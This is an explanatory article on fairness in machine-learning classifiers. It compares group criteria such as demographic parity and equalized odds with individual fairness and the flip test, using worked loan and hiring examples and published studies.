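# Individual fairness and group fairness in machine learning: does a prediction survive changing only the sensitive attribute?

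## Fairness between groups and fairness between individuals

Banks, employers and courts act on the predictions of machine learning systems, which learn from past records to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. Research on fairness in machine learning studies whether these predictions put people at a disadvantage because of traits such as sex, race or age. Researchers check this in two main ways. Group fairness requires that some statistic of a model's decisions or errors, such as the share of people who get a loan, be equal for groups such as women and men. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the respects relevant to the task get similar predictions.

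A model can meet a group requirement and still decide differently about one person because of her sex. For example, a bank might estimate each loan applicant's chance of repaying and approve women above 0.60 and men above 0.50. With these cut-offs, it approves exactly half of the women who apply and exactly half of the men. The bank may have chosen the cut-offs to make its approval rates equal. It refuses a woman whose estimate is 0.55, but would approve her if her recorded sex were changed to "male" and her income, debts and payment history stayed the same.

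This bank is invented, but a similar decision reached a tribunal in Finland. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was buying building materials online. He had no payment defaults, and the company did not look at his income. A scoring service rated him by his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue, and gave men fewer points than women because men default more often. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice in 2018. In a statement published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman who brought the case called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting and said the procedure was not exceptional.

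### Scores, thresholds and proxies

The bank's system is a classifier, a model that sorts people into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Many classifiers compute a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of some outcome, and compare it with a threshold. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) write R for the score and t for the threshold. The prediction Ŷ is 1 (approve) if R is greater than t, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. Y is the actual outcome, 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for a default. A is the sensitive attribute, a recorded trait such as sex, race or age on which decisions should not improperly depend, and X is everything else in the record. Lawyers and many researchers call A a protected attribute.

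Deleting A to address the woman's complaint would make the model attribute-blind, meaning that it does not receive the sensitive attribute when it predicts. Hardt and colleagues consider this ineffective, because other features, called proxies, often carry the same information. Postcodes are a familiar example. In redlining, lenders withheld services from whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes an informal study of Facebook, which found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends were enough to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own stated preference would hide very little.

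Proxies vary in strength, and the strongest correspond exactly to the sensitive attribute. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) points out that British courts have treated the state retirement age as an exact proxy for sex, at a time when it differed for men and women. Most proxies are weaker, and a model can combine many weak ones.

### Three ways to compare groups

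Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply to the invented bank, and that someone knows how each of them would have behaved with a loan. (A real bank never learns this about the people it refuses.)

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 40 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 10 |
| Would default, approved | 2 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. With A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men, the formula is

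P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The bank approves 48 + 2 = 50 women and 40 + 10 = 50 men, so it satisfies demographic parity.

Hardt and colleagues have two objections to this criterion. First, a bank could choose carefully among the women and carelessly among the men and still pass, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally, since a model with little training data on one group will predict poorly for that group. Second, the criterion rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in their actual outcomes. A bank with perfect foresight would fail because it would approve 60 of these women and 50 of these men.

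Their alternatives take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity looks only at the people who would repay, and requires that they have the same chance of approval in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

This chance is the true positive rate. It is 48 out of 60 for women and 40 out of 50 for men, or 80% for both, so the bank also satisfies equal opportunity.

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for the people who would default:

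P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The bank fails equalized odds because its false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, differs between women and men. It approves 2 of the 40 women who would default (5%) and 10 of the 50 men who would (20%), so a man who would default is four times as likely to get a loan as a woman who would. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, which is a large part of the criterion's appeal.

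Experiments usually report the size of the gap between groups rather than a pass or fail. Equalized odds involves two gaps. Combining them into a single figure means ignoring their signs, because otherwise an advantage for women in one rate could cancel an advantage for men in the other.

All three criteria are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", because they depend only on how predictions, outcomes and group membership occur together, which in the example means the eight counts in the table. The woman with the estimate of 0.55 is one of the 50 women refused, and the bank would have approved her as a man. This can't be calculated from the counts and can only be found by running the model on the altered record.

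Dwork and colleagues described several ways a decision-maker could maintain demographic parity and still treat individuals badly. A firm audited on how many minority candidates it interviews can invite enough of them without trying to choose the best ones. A hostile firm can deliberately pick unqualified members of a group to build up a bad record, then use that record to justify excluding the group. Ignorance can cause similar harm. If the most talented students of one culture go into engineering and those of another go into finance, a recruiter who looks for finance graduates in both groups will take equal shares of each but miss the most talented students in the first. This mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so hiding the sensitive attribute would not prevent it.

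### Similar people, similar predictions

Their own proposal starts from the individual: any two people who are similar with respect to a particular task should get similar classifications. To make this exact, Dwork and colleagues assume a distance d between people. It is 0 for two people whom the task gives no reason to tell apart, and it grows as they differ in ways that matter. The requirement is then a Lipschitz condition, the mathematician's term for a limit on how fast something may change:

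D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two people, M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the classifier gives x each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. The predictions for two people may differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the people. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) writes L explicitly, whereas Dwork and colleagues include it in the distance.

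For a loan, the simplest choice of D is the difference between two people's chances of approval. With L = 1, two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may have chances of 70% and 75%, but not 70% and 80%. At a distance of 1, the condition allows any difference in their chances. Dwork and colleagues also consider a version of D that uses the ratio of the probabilities, so a change from 1% to 2% counts as much larger than a change from 50% to 51%.

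The condition uses probabilities because a hard threshold would often break it. With a threshold of 0.6, two applicants with estimates of 0.599 and 0.601 may be almost the same on paper, yet one is certain to be refused and the other is certain to be approved. A classifier that decides partly by chance can change the probability of approval gradually as the estimate changes. Giving everybody the same chance would also satisfy the condition, but it would be useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that best serves the decision-maker among those that meet the condition. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find it once somebody has supplied the distance.

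### Who decides what counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the distance d is the hard part. Ideally, d would reflect who is truly alike for the task, but they write that in practice it will be society's best current approximation. They want it to be public and open to argument, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

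Part of the difficulty is moral. Two university applicants may have the same test score even though one went to a much poorer school. Some admissions offices add points to disadvantaged students' scores because they believe a score does not capture potential that a student had no chance to develop. This in effect changes the distance between the applicants. Another office might compare the scores without adjusting them. Both offices could satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still admit different people.

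Past injustice reflected in the data can also distort the measured distance between two people. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) computes a "fair risk score" for each person from features that it treats as relatively fair, and for criminal defendants it uses the number of prior offences. But a record of prior offences depends partly on whom the police arrest. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem at length. If officers patrol one district more heavily than another, two people who behave identically in different districts can have different records and so appear far apart.

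Several researchers have tried to learn the distance by asking people. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) notes that one earlier method needs error-free answers to simple comparisons among three people, as well as some numerical answers to questions like "how far is this person from that one?", which are hard to get in practice. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) describes a less demanding task. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of defendants from each of two communities, African-American and Caucasian, and marked which pairs were similarly situated. The profile cards gave age, sex, charge and criminal history but not race, although the task's heading named the population. A further study asked what gap in scores would be acceptable between two similar defendants. This separates how alike people are from how much difference in treatment their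 differences can justify, two judgements that the Lipschitz condition combines.

How much the choice of distance matters seems to depend on the setting. In the experiments of *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), changing the distance had little effect on measured individual fairness in a hiring task, but in fraud detection one distance gave a clearly different result.

If sex should not count at all, two records that differ only in sex are at distance zero, and the condition requires the same prediction for both. This comparison avoids most of the difficulty of defining a distance, because nobody has to decide how a year of age compares with a missed payment. The flip rate measures how often a model breaks this narrower rule. It is the share of people whose predicted class changes when only the sensitive attribute in their record is changed. A correction made for group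 fairness can raise the flip rate, as the bank's two thresholds suggest.

### Where the correction happens

Researchers sort methods for making models fairer by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing methods change the training data, for example by giving some records more weight than others. In-processing methods change the training objective, typically by penalizing gaps between groups as well as wrong predictions. Post-processing methods adjust the trained model's outputs without changing the model, as the bank does when it sets a separate threshold for each sex.

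Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, reviewed work that addresses group and individual fairness together. They kept papers that built both ideas into a method or an evaluation and excluded many that mentioned both only in the introduction. Their summary tables list sixteen works. About 60% of the methods are in-processing, 25% pre-processing and 19% post-processing (one method belongs to two stages), and 56% have public code. Individual fairness has been used less in applied work than group fairness, which the reviewers attribute to the difficulty of specifying a distance.

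### Three datasets

Most of the evidence in this small field comes from three datasets. Of the sixteen works, nine use Adult, nine use German Credit and eight use COMPAS, and thirteen use at least one of the three. (The review's text gives each as about 20% of studies, but that figure better fits each dataset's share of all dataset uses.) These datasets are also common in the wider field. Among 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021, Fabris and colleagues counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists the same three as the most used, and new work such as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still tests on them.

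The Adult dataset holds 48,842 records from a United States census survey of March 1994. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Few people need this prediction in practice. Fabris and colleagues also warn that both accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to the choice of income threshold.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the data, on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to audit the tool for racial bias. The task is to predict whether a defendant will commit a new offence within two years. But the data record re-arrests, not all new offences, so a model that looks fair on COMPAS may be fair only with respect to arrests.

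German Credit is the smallest and oldest of these datasets. It has 1,000 records of people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict whether they paid every instalment on time. It is poorly suited to tests that change only the sex in a record, because it stores sex and marital status in one variable, and a single code covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. The original documentation described this coding incorrectly. Nobody can recover the sex of the borrowers, yet many papers have extracted a "sex" column and run experiments on it. A flip test on that column does not reliably change the applicant's sex.

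Results from a few datasets may also not carry over to others. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) collected 44 datasets and ran seven well-known fairness methods and an uncorrected baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, 5,440 models in all. The methods often changed measured accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01. Where they had a larger effect, their ranking varied between datasets and none was consistently best. The study measured only group gaps, though individual measures could easily vary as much. When the researchers tried to predict the change in equalized odds from dataset properties, the one that mattered for all seven methods was how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute, that is, how strong the proxies are.

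## How the flip test is computed and what a perfect score means

The flip test needs a finished model and a set of records, usually ones that the model did not see in training. The tester goes through the records one at a time:

1. Run the model on the record and note the predicted class.
2. Copy the record and change only the sensitive attribute, for example from "female" to "male".
3. Run the model on the copy.
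4. Note whether the predicted class has changed.

The flip rate is the number of changed classes divided by the number of records. For an attribute with two values, coded 0 and 1, the formula is

Flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[Ŷ(xᵢ, 0) ≠ Ŷ(xᵢ, 1)]

Here n is the number of people, and xᵢ is everything in person i's record except the sensitive attribute. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false, and Σᵢ adds these terms over all people. Flip consistency is one minus the flip rate. If 30 predictions out of 1,000 change, the flip rate is 3% and flip consistency is 97%.

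The formula does not use the actual outcome Y, so a bank can run the test on people it refused, although it cannot check equalized odds for them. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, count this as a practical advantage because a tester can generate any number of test cases without knowing the right answers.

A second version of the test compares scores instead of classes. For each person, it subtracts the score with the attribute set to 0 from the score with it set to 1, giving R(xᵢ, 1) − R(xᵢ, 0). The tester can average either these signed differences or their absolute values. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also let a model pass if the two scores differ by no more than a small tolerance.

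### Ten applicants

Suppose a bank approves a loan when its model scores the applicant above 0.50. The model has learned that salaried men repay slightly more often than salaried women, and that self-employed men repay slightly less often than self-employed women. Changing an applicant's record from woman to man raises the score by 0.06 if the applicant is salaried and lowers it by 0.06 if the applicant is self-employed.

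| Applicant | Recorded sex | Work | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | Salaried | 0.47 | 0.53 | Yes, to approved |
| 2 | Woman | Salaried | 0.72 | 0.78 | No |
| 3 | Woman | Self-employed | 0.53 | 0.47 | Yes, to refused |
| 4 | Woman | Self-employed | 0.38 | 0.32 | No |
| 5 | Woman | Self-employed | 0.66 | 0.60 | No |
| 6 | Man | Salaried | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes, to refused |
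| 7 | Man | Salaried | 0.80 | 0.86 | No |
| 8 | Man | Salaried | 0.30 | 0.36 | No |
| 9 | Man | Self-employed | 0.54 | 0.48 | Yes, to approved |
| 10 | Man | Self-employed | 0.71 | 0.65 | No |

The bank approves three of the five women and three of the five men, so its decisions satisfy demographic parity. But four of the ten decisions would change if only the recorded sex were changed, so the flip rate is 0.4 and flip consistency is 0.6.

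With the change, applicants 1 and 9 would gain approval and applicants 3 and 6 would lose it, so the number of approvals stays at six. Five scores rise by 0.06 and five fall by 0.06, so the average signed change is zero, while the average size of the change, ignoring signs, is 0.06. An analyst who looked only at the number of approvals and the average signed change would wrongly conclude that sex has no effect.

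Flips in opposite directions can nearly cancel in real data too. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained models on data from the US National Institute of Justice to predict whether released prisoners would reoffend. Joshi then changed the recorded race of 14,801 Black people. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the prediction changed for 392 of them (2.6%), 208 in one direction and 184 in the other. With linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted features, it changed for 354 (2.4%), all in the same direction.

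Joshi judged these results with McNemar's test, which checks whether predictions flip equally often in each direction. The random forest passed and linear discriminant analysis failed. Passing means only that the flips roughly balance, and 392 people would still have received a different prediction if their sensitive attribute had been changed.

Overall, linear discriminant analysis gave white people the favourable prediction more often than Black people, by 4.9 percentage points. Yet changing the recorded race from Black to white changed the prediction for 354 Black people, and every one of those changes was to the less favourable prediction. So a group can do worse on average even when the model gives its members a small advantage for their race, if their other features count against them.

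### Other names for the test

Researchers have given this calculation several names. Galhotra and colleagues call it causal discrimination, because the tester changes one input and observes the effect on the output. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, say a person's record has "individual bias" if the predicted class changes, and they average this over the test records. Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) use the term "flip rate" in *FairMask* and take the measure from earlier work by Chakraborty. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) quote another researcher's "twin test", in which twins who share everything except gender should get identical predictions. In software testing, a record that fails is often called an "individual discriminatory instance", as in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025).

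Situation testing is older than the flip test and compares real people, whereas the flip test compares a person with an altered copy. It began as a legal method for showing discrimination by comparing how a decision-maker treats similar people who differ in a protected trait. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) adapted it to datasets in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*. For each person in a protected group, their procedure finds the most similar people inside the group and the most similar people outside it. If the two sets of neighbours received significantly different decisions, it labels the person as discriminated against. The procedure works on recorded decisions, so an investigator can use it without access to the model.

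Real people are harder to match. Joshi paired each Black person with the most similar white person in the data. Under logistic regression, another method based on weighted features, changing the recorded race altered only 41 predictions (0.3%), but the paired people received different predictions about 40% of the time. Random pairs would have differed about 38% of the time, given how often the model made each prediction. The matched people were probably not very similar, so most of this disagreement isn't evidence of discrimination.

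### Agreement with neighbours

A different measure, neighbour consistency, has a confusingly similar name. It comes from Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, and compares each person's prediction with the average prediction of the k most similar people in the data:

Neighbour consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | Ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ Ŷⱼ |

The inner sum runs over person i's k nearest neighbours. If a woman is approved (Ŷ = 1) and so are three of her five neighbours, their average prediction is 0.6 and she contributes a disagreement of 0.4. A value of 1 means everybody gets the same prediction as all their neighbours.

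The formula printed in the original paper subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions instead of their average, and divides by k only at the end. Taken literally, it can give a low score even when everybody is treated alike. If a bank approves everybody and k is 5, each person contributes |1 − 5| = 4, and the measure comes to 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), which found neighbour consistency to be the most popular similarity-based measure, reprints this formula. Older documentation for AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, also printed it, although the toolkit's code did take the average. The current AIF360 page for the "consistency score" gives the corrected formula.

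The older code also searches for neighbours among the same records it is scoring, so a person normally counts as her own nearest neighbour. With the default of five neighbours, only four are other people. Even if all four get the opposite prediction, she contributes a disagreement of 0.8 instead of 1, and the measure cannot fall below 0.2 unless some records are identical. Two studies that both report "consistency" may therefore have calculated different things. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses the corrected formula and acknowledges that some critics think averaging can hide how individuals are treated.

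Flip consistency and neighbour consistency can give very different scores for the same model. For example, ten applicants have incomes of €30,000, €31,000 and so on up to €39,000, and a model approves those whose income is an even number of thousands. The model ignores sex, so its flip consistency is 1. If similarity depends only on income and k is 2, each of the eight applicants in the middle has two neighbours with the opposite decision and contributes a disagreement of 1. The applicants at the two ends each have one neighbour with the same decision and one with the opposite decision, so they contribute 0.5 each. The total is 9, so neighbour consistency is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1.

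In another example, five women work between 18 and 22 hours a week and five men work between 38 and 42. The model approves every man and refuses every woman, based only on recorded sex. If similarity is measured by working hours, each person's two nearest neighbours are of the same sex. Everyone therefore gets the same decision as their neighbours, and neighbour consistency is a perfect 1. Flip consistency is 0, because changing the recorded sex would reverse all ten decisions. Something similar can happen in real data where women and men differ a lot in their jobs or working hours.

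### Why an attribute-blind model always passes

For an attribute-blind model, the original record and the altered copy are the same input. If the model is also deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, the predicted class cannot change. We therefore know without running the test that the flip rate is 0 for any set of people.

A gap between groups can remain even with a perfect score. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of loan software that uses only income and savings. If older people have more of both on average, the software will approve a larger share of them without receiving anyone's age.

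Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, measured such a gap on the Adult data. They trained a neural network to predict high income and left race and gender out of its inputs, so it would score 100% for flip consistency on both attributes. Its average odds difference, which is the mean of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates, was −0.151 for gender and −0.061 for race, where 0 would mean no gap on average.

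Proxies can make a pass meaningless. The Adult dataset has a field for a person's relationship to the rest of the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife". A model that did not receive the field for sex could refuse every wife, approve every husband, and still pass. A model that refuses every applicant also passes. A perfect score is more informative when the model receives the sensitive attribute, because its decisions could then have depended on it.

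The score also depends on which part of the system the tester runs. The bank with separate cut-offs for women and men might estimate the chance of repayment without using sex. A flip test on the estimate would then give a perfect score, but the final decision would change for every applicant whose estimate lies between 0.50 and 0.60. Any test of a post-processing method therefore has to include the post-processing and pass the altered attribute to it.

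### More than two values, more than one attribute

Race, age and nationality have more than two values, so the tester has to decide which changes to try. Galhotra and colleagues count a person as affected if at least one other value would change the output, so the share of people affected tends to rise with the number of values. Lohia and colleagues point out that each alternative also requires another run of the model, which can be too expensive if a company pays for every prediction. Many studies merge the values into two groups instead, as *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does with "privileged" and "unprivileged".

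*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) counts how many distinct outputs a model gives across all values of the sensitive attribute. Suppose an insurer's model is tested on two customers under ten nationalities each, and it gives one customer two different prices and the other ten. A flip rate would count each customer once, but this measure would give them scores of 2 and 10.

The same rule extends to several attributes at once. Galhotra and colleagues proved that adding an attribute never lowers the result, because anyone affected by a change of sex alone is still affected when the tester may change sex, race or both. Results for different sets of attributes are therefore hard to compare. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding fairness problems in code, reports that predictions changed for 96% of 500 people sampled from Adult. But the tool varied age, race, sex and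 country of origin, which have 71, 5, 2 and 42 values, or 29,820 combinations. For most people, a model that uses age to predict income will give a different class for at least one of those combinations, so the 96% figure is little evidence about the effect of sex or race.

On German Credit, where the tool varied age and sex, nearly every person was affected. Yet the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.94, above the 0.8 rule of thumb in American employment guidelines.

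Testing each attribute separately has the opposite problem, because it can miss people. Suppose that a black woman has a score of 0.44, that the threshold is 0.50, and that the model adds 0.04 for men and 0.04 for white applicants. Changing her sex or her race alone raises her score to 0.48, and she is still refused. Changing both raises it to 0.52, and she is approved. Lawyers call this intersectional discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, found that it is not captured by a test for what they call multiple discrimination, in which a person must be disadvantaged on each attribute separately. Legal scholars have complained that European non-discrimination law recognises only multiple discrimination.

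### Records that do not fit together

Changing one field can make a record contradict itself. If the tester changes only the sex field for a married man in the Adult dataset, the copy describes a woman listed as a husband. The training data contains few or no such records, so the model's prediction may be arbitrary. The value "husband" also still indicates that the person is male. If the model relies on that field more than on the sex field, the flip rate will understate how much its predictions depend on sex.

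The procedure in *Fairness Invariants* changes the sensitive attribute and also updates fields that depend on it, such as changing "husband" to "wife". That update is easy to defend, but it is less clear which other fields should change. A woman's salary or years of experience might also have been different if she had been a man. Counterfactual fairness, a stricter idea discussed later, requires changing everything the attribute causes, while the ordinary flip test leaves all of it fixed. Since few studies describe how they handled fields such as "husband", two flip rates for the same dataset may not be comparable.

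The German Credit dataset combines sex and marital status in one field, so changing a person's sex can also change their marital status. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, relied on the dataset's incorrect documentation, according to which no record described a single woman. A single man could therefore only be changed to a "married or divorced female". Their logistic regression gave that code a weight of −0.08, "single male" 0.16 and "married male" −0.04, so the change lowers his total by 0.24, of which 0.20 is the difference between single and married men. Verma and Rubin avoided this by comparing only people who were married or divorced. The classifier still failed their test for causal discrimination, but the faulty codes make this weak evidence about sex.

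Some testing tools generate inputs instead of using real records. Themis, built by Galhotra and colleagues, picks them at random from a list of permitted values. This can uncover faults that no current customer would trigger. But many random combinations describe people who hardly exist, such as teenagers with doctorates and large savings, and each counts as much as a typical applicant. Galhotra and colleagues therefore distinguish the rate over all possible inputs from the "apparent" rate in a particular population, such as a bank's customers. The apparent rate is more useful for estimating how many people a model affects.

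### Thresholds and chance

The flip rate counts only changes that move a person's score across the threshold, so it depends on how many scores are close to the threshold. In the ten-applicant example, all four people whose decisions changed had scores between 0.46 and 0.54. If the bank raised its threshold from 0.50 to 0.58, the flip rate would drop from 40% to zero, although changing recorded sex would still move every score by 0.06. Reporting the average size of the score change as well as the flip rate would show that the model had not improved.

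A borderline decision is weak grounds for an individual complaint, since a tiny change in any feature might have reversed it. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that courts often want evidence that rules out chance. Their method compares groups of people similar to the complainant and reports a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the difference in treatment. With it, they found cases of discrimination even when changing the sensitive attribute would not have changed the complainant's own prediction.

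Models that decide partly by chance cause a different problem, because their predictions can change even when the record stays the same. Dwork and colleagues recommended such models for individual fairness. The equalized odds correction of Hardt and colleagues can also be random. Lohia and colleagues explain that it calculates how often to reverse each kind of prediction, then randomly selects the people whose predictions it reverses.

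Suppose a model ignores sex and approves an applicant with a probability of 70%. The tester runs it once on the original record and once on a copy with only sex changed, with a fresh random draw each time. The probability that one run approves the applicant and the other refuses is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If all applicants were like this one, the test would give a flip rate of about 42% even though the model ignores sex.

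If a model's decisions are partly random, the tester can keep chance from affecting the comparison by using the same random number for both records. Say the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and approves a person if the number is below their probability of approval. If a woman's probability is 70% and changing her recorded sex to male raises it to 75%, the decision changes only when the number falls between 0.70 and 0.75, which happens 5% of the time. With two separate draws, the decisions would differ 40% of the time. If the tester can't control the random numbers, they can run each unaltered record twice and measure how often the decision changes by chance.

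## What can be proved about parity and the flip test

Suppose an employer scores job applicants with an attribute-blind model and interviews everyone who scores above 0.5. Men's scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0, and women's from 0 to 0.8. The employer therefore interviews 62.5% of the men and 37.5% of the women. Changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision, so the flip rate is 0.

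To reach demographic parity, the employer raises the threshold to 0.6 for men and lowers it to 0.4 for women. It now interviews half of each group, but it turns down a man who scores 0.5 and interviews a woman with the same score. Changing the recorded sex reverses the decision for everyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.6, which is 25% of each group.

| | One threshold (0.5) | Two thresholds (0.6 for men, 0.4 for women) |
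|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 62.5% | 50% |
| Women interviewed | 37.5% | 50% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 25% |

The flip rate depends on how unequal the two groups' scores were. Half of the women score above 0.4 and a quarter score above 0.6, so a quarter of them flip. This share equals the gap between men and women at a single threshold of 0.6 (50% against 25%). Likewise, the share of men who flip equals the gap at a single threshold of 0.4 (75% against 50%). These equalities hold for any attribute-blind score when separate thresholds give both groups the same rate. If both gaps had been 2 percentage points, only 2% of applicants would have flipped.

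### Why the smallest correction uses the attribute

Benítez-Peña and colleagues make a more general version of this argument in their review. They start with a finished model whose score R differs between groups. A correction T takes the score and the sensitive attribute A and returns a new score. Among all the corrections that make the new score independent of A, they look for the one that changes the scores least:

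minimise E[(R − T(R, A))²], subject to T(R, A) ⊥ A

Here E is the average over all people, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Independence is stronger than demographic parity at one threshold, because it requires the new scores to have the same distribution in both groups, which makes the rates equal at every threshold.

The review concludes that T has to depend on A, so T(r, 0) and T(r, 1) differ for some score r. An attribute-blind model gives the same score to two people whose records differ only in sex. If that score is r, the correction gives them different scores. Since the distance between them is zero, this breaks the Lipschitz condition for every constant L.

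The review does not explain why T must depend on A. For continuous scores, the smallest correction keeps the members of each group in their original order, because swapping two people would require larger changes than necessary. If T did not depend on A, it would apply the same order-preserving function to everyone, and two groups that differed before the correction would still differ after it.

In the employer's case, with equal numbers of men and women, the smallest correction subtracts 0.1 from every man's score and adds 0.1 to every woman's. Both groups then range from 0.1 to 0.9. If a man and a woman both scored 0.5, he now has 0.4 and she has 0.6. A single threshold of 0.5 on the new scores gives the same decisions as the two separate thresholds did. Reject option classification also fails the flip test, because it decides borderline cases by group.

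The result applies only to corrections that try to keep the changes small. Other corrections can reach parity without using sex. One could give everyone the same score. Another could select only the applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.8, which is half of the men and half of the women. Nobody's decision would flip if only their sex were changed, but the employer would turn down every man who scores above 0.8, the top quarter of the men.

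Equal selection rates at a single threshold are easier to reach than full independence. If men's and women's scores had the same median but men's were more spread out, a threshold at that median would select half of each group.

The argument also assumes that the correction uses only the score and the attribute. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) correct a finished model to parity using the other features in the record. Their corrected model doesn't use the attribute at prediction time, so it automatically passes the flip test.

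### Parity without flips

Retraining gives the employer more options, because a new model can use different features. Suppose the first model used years of experience, which men have more of on average, and a skills test on which men and women do equally well. A new model that uses only the test would select equal shares of both groups at any threshold. Its flip rate would be 0 because it would not receive the applicant's sex. But if experience helps predict job performance, the new model would be less accurate.

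Parity conflicts with the flip test only when a method reaches parity by giving people with the same features different decisions because of their recorded sex. Separate thresholds for each sex do this explicitly, and a model that receives sex as an input can learn to do it during training.

### How far similar treatment limits the gap

The relationship also matters in the other direction: if a model treats similar people similarly, how large can the gap between groups be? Dwork and colleagues proved that for a model that satisfies their Lipschitz condition, the gap is at most the earthmover distance between the groups:

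| P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) | ≤ d_EM

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains the earthmover distance in terms of moving sand. Each group is a pile of sand spread over the possible kinds of people. The work needed to move a unit of sand equals the distance it moves, and the earthmover distance is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other.

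For example, 80% of the men who apply for a loan might have a long credit history, but only 50% of the women. The distance between a person with a long history and a person with a short one is 0.3. Making the women's distribution match the men's means moving 30% of it a distance of 0.3, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Under a Lipschitz model, the approval rates for men and women can therefore differ by at most 9 percentage points.

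To prove the bound, match each woman with a man so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This average is the earthmover distance between the two groups. Under the Lipschitz condition, the chances of approval for the two people in a pair differ by at most the distance between them. Averaging over all the pairs shows that the gap between the groups' approval rates is at most the earthmover distance.

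Dwork and colleagues also proved that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some Lipschitz model has a gap equal to the bound. In the loan example, a bank could approve people with a long history 80% of the time and people with a short history 50% of the time. It would then approve 74% of the men and 65% of the women, exactly 9 points apart.

If the distance between two of the employer's applicants is the difference between their scores, a Lipschitz model can have a gap in interview rates of at most 20 percentage points, because the women's scores have to move up by 0.2 on average to match the men's. Interviewing each applicant with a probability equal to their score reaches this limit, with 60% of the men and 40% of the women interviewed. The single threshold of 0.5 has a larger gap, 25 points. It can exceed the limit because it breaks the Lipschitz condition, even though its flip rate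 is 0.

Individual fairness in this sense guarantees near-parity only if the groups are already close to each other according to the chosen distance. Dwork and colleagues use an example about loan advertisements to explain what can go wrong when they are not. In numbers, their example could look like this:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 90 | 90 |
| High credit score | 10 | 810 |
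| Total | 100 | 900 |

A lender might show a better offer to people with high scores, who make up 90% of the majority but only 10% of the minority, and a worse offer to people with low scores. The Lipschitz condition allows this if high scorers and low scorers are far apart. A hostile lender could replace the worse offer with a message that drives customers away, and so lose 90% of its minority customers but only 10% of its majority customers.

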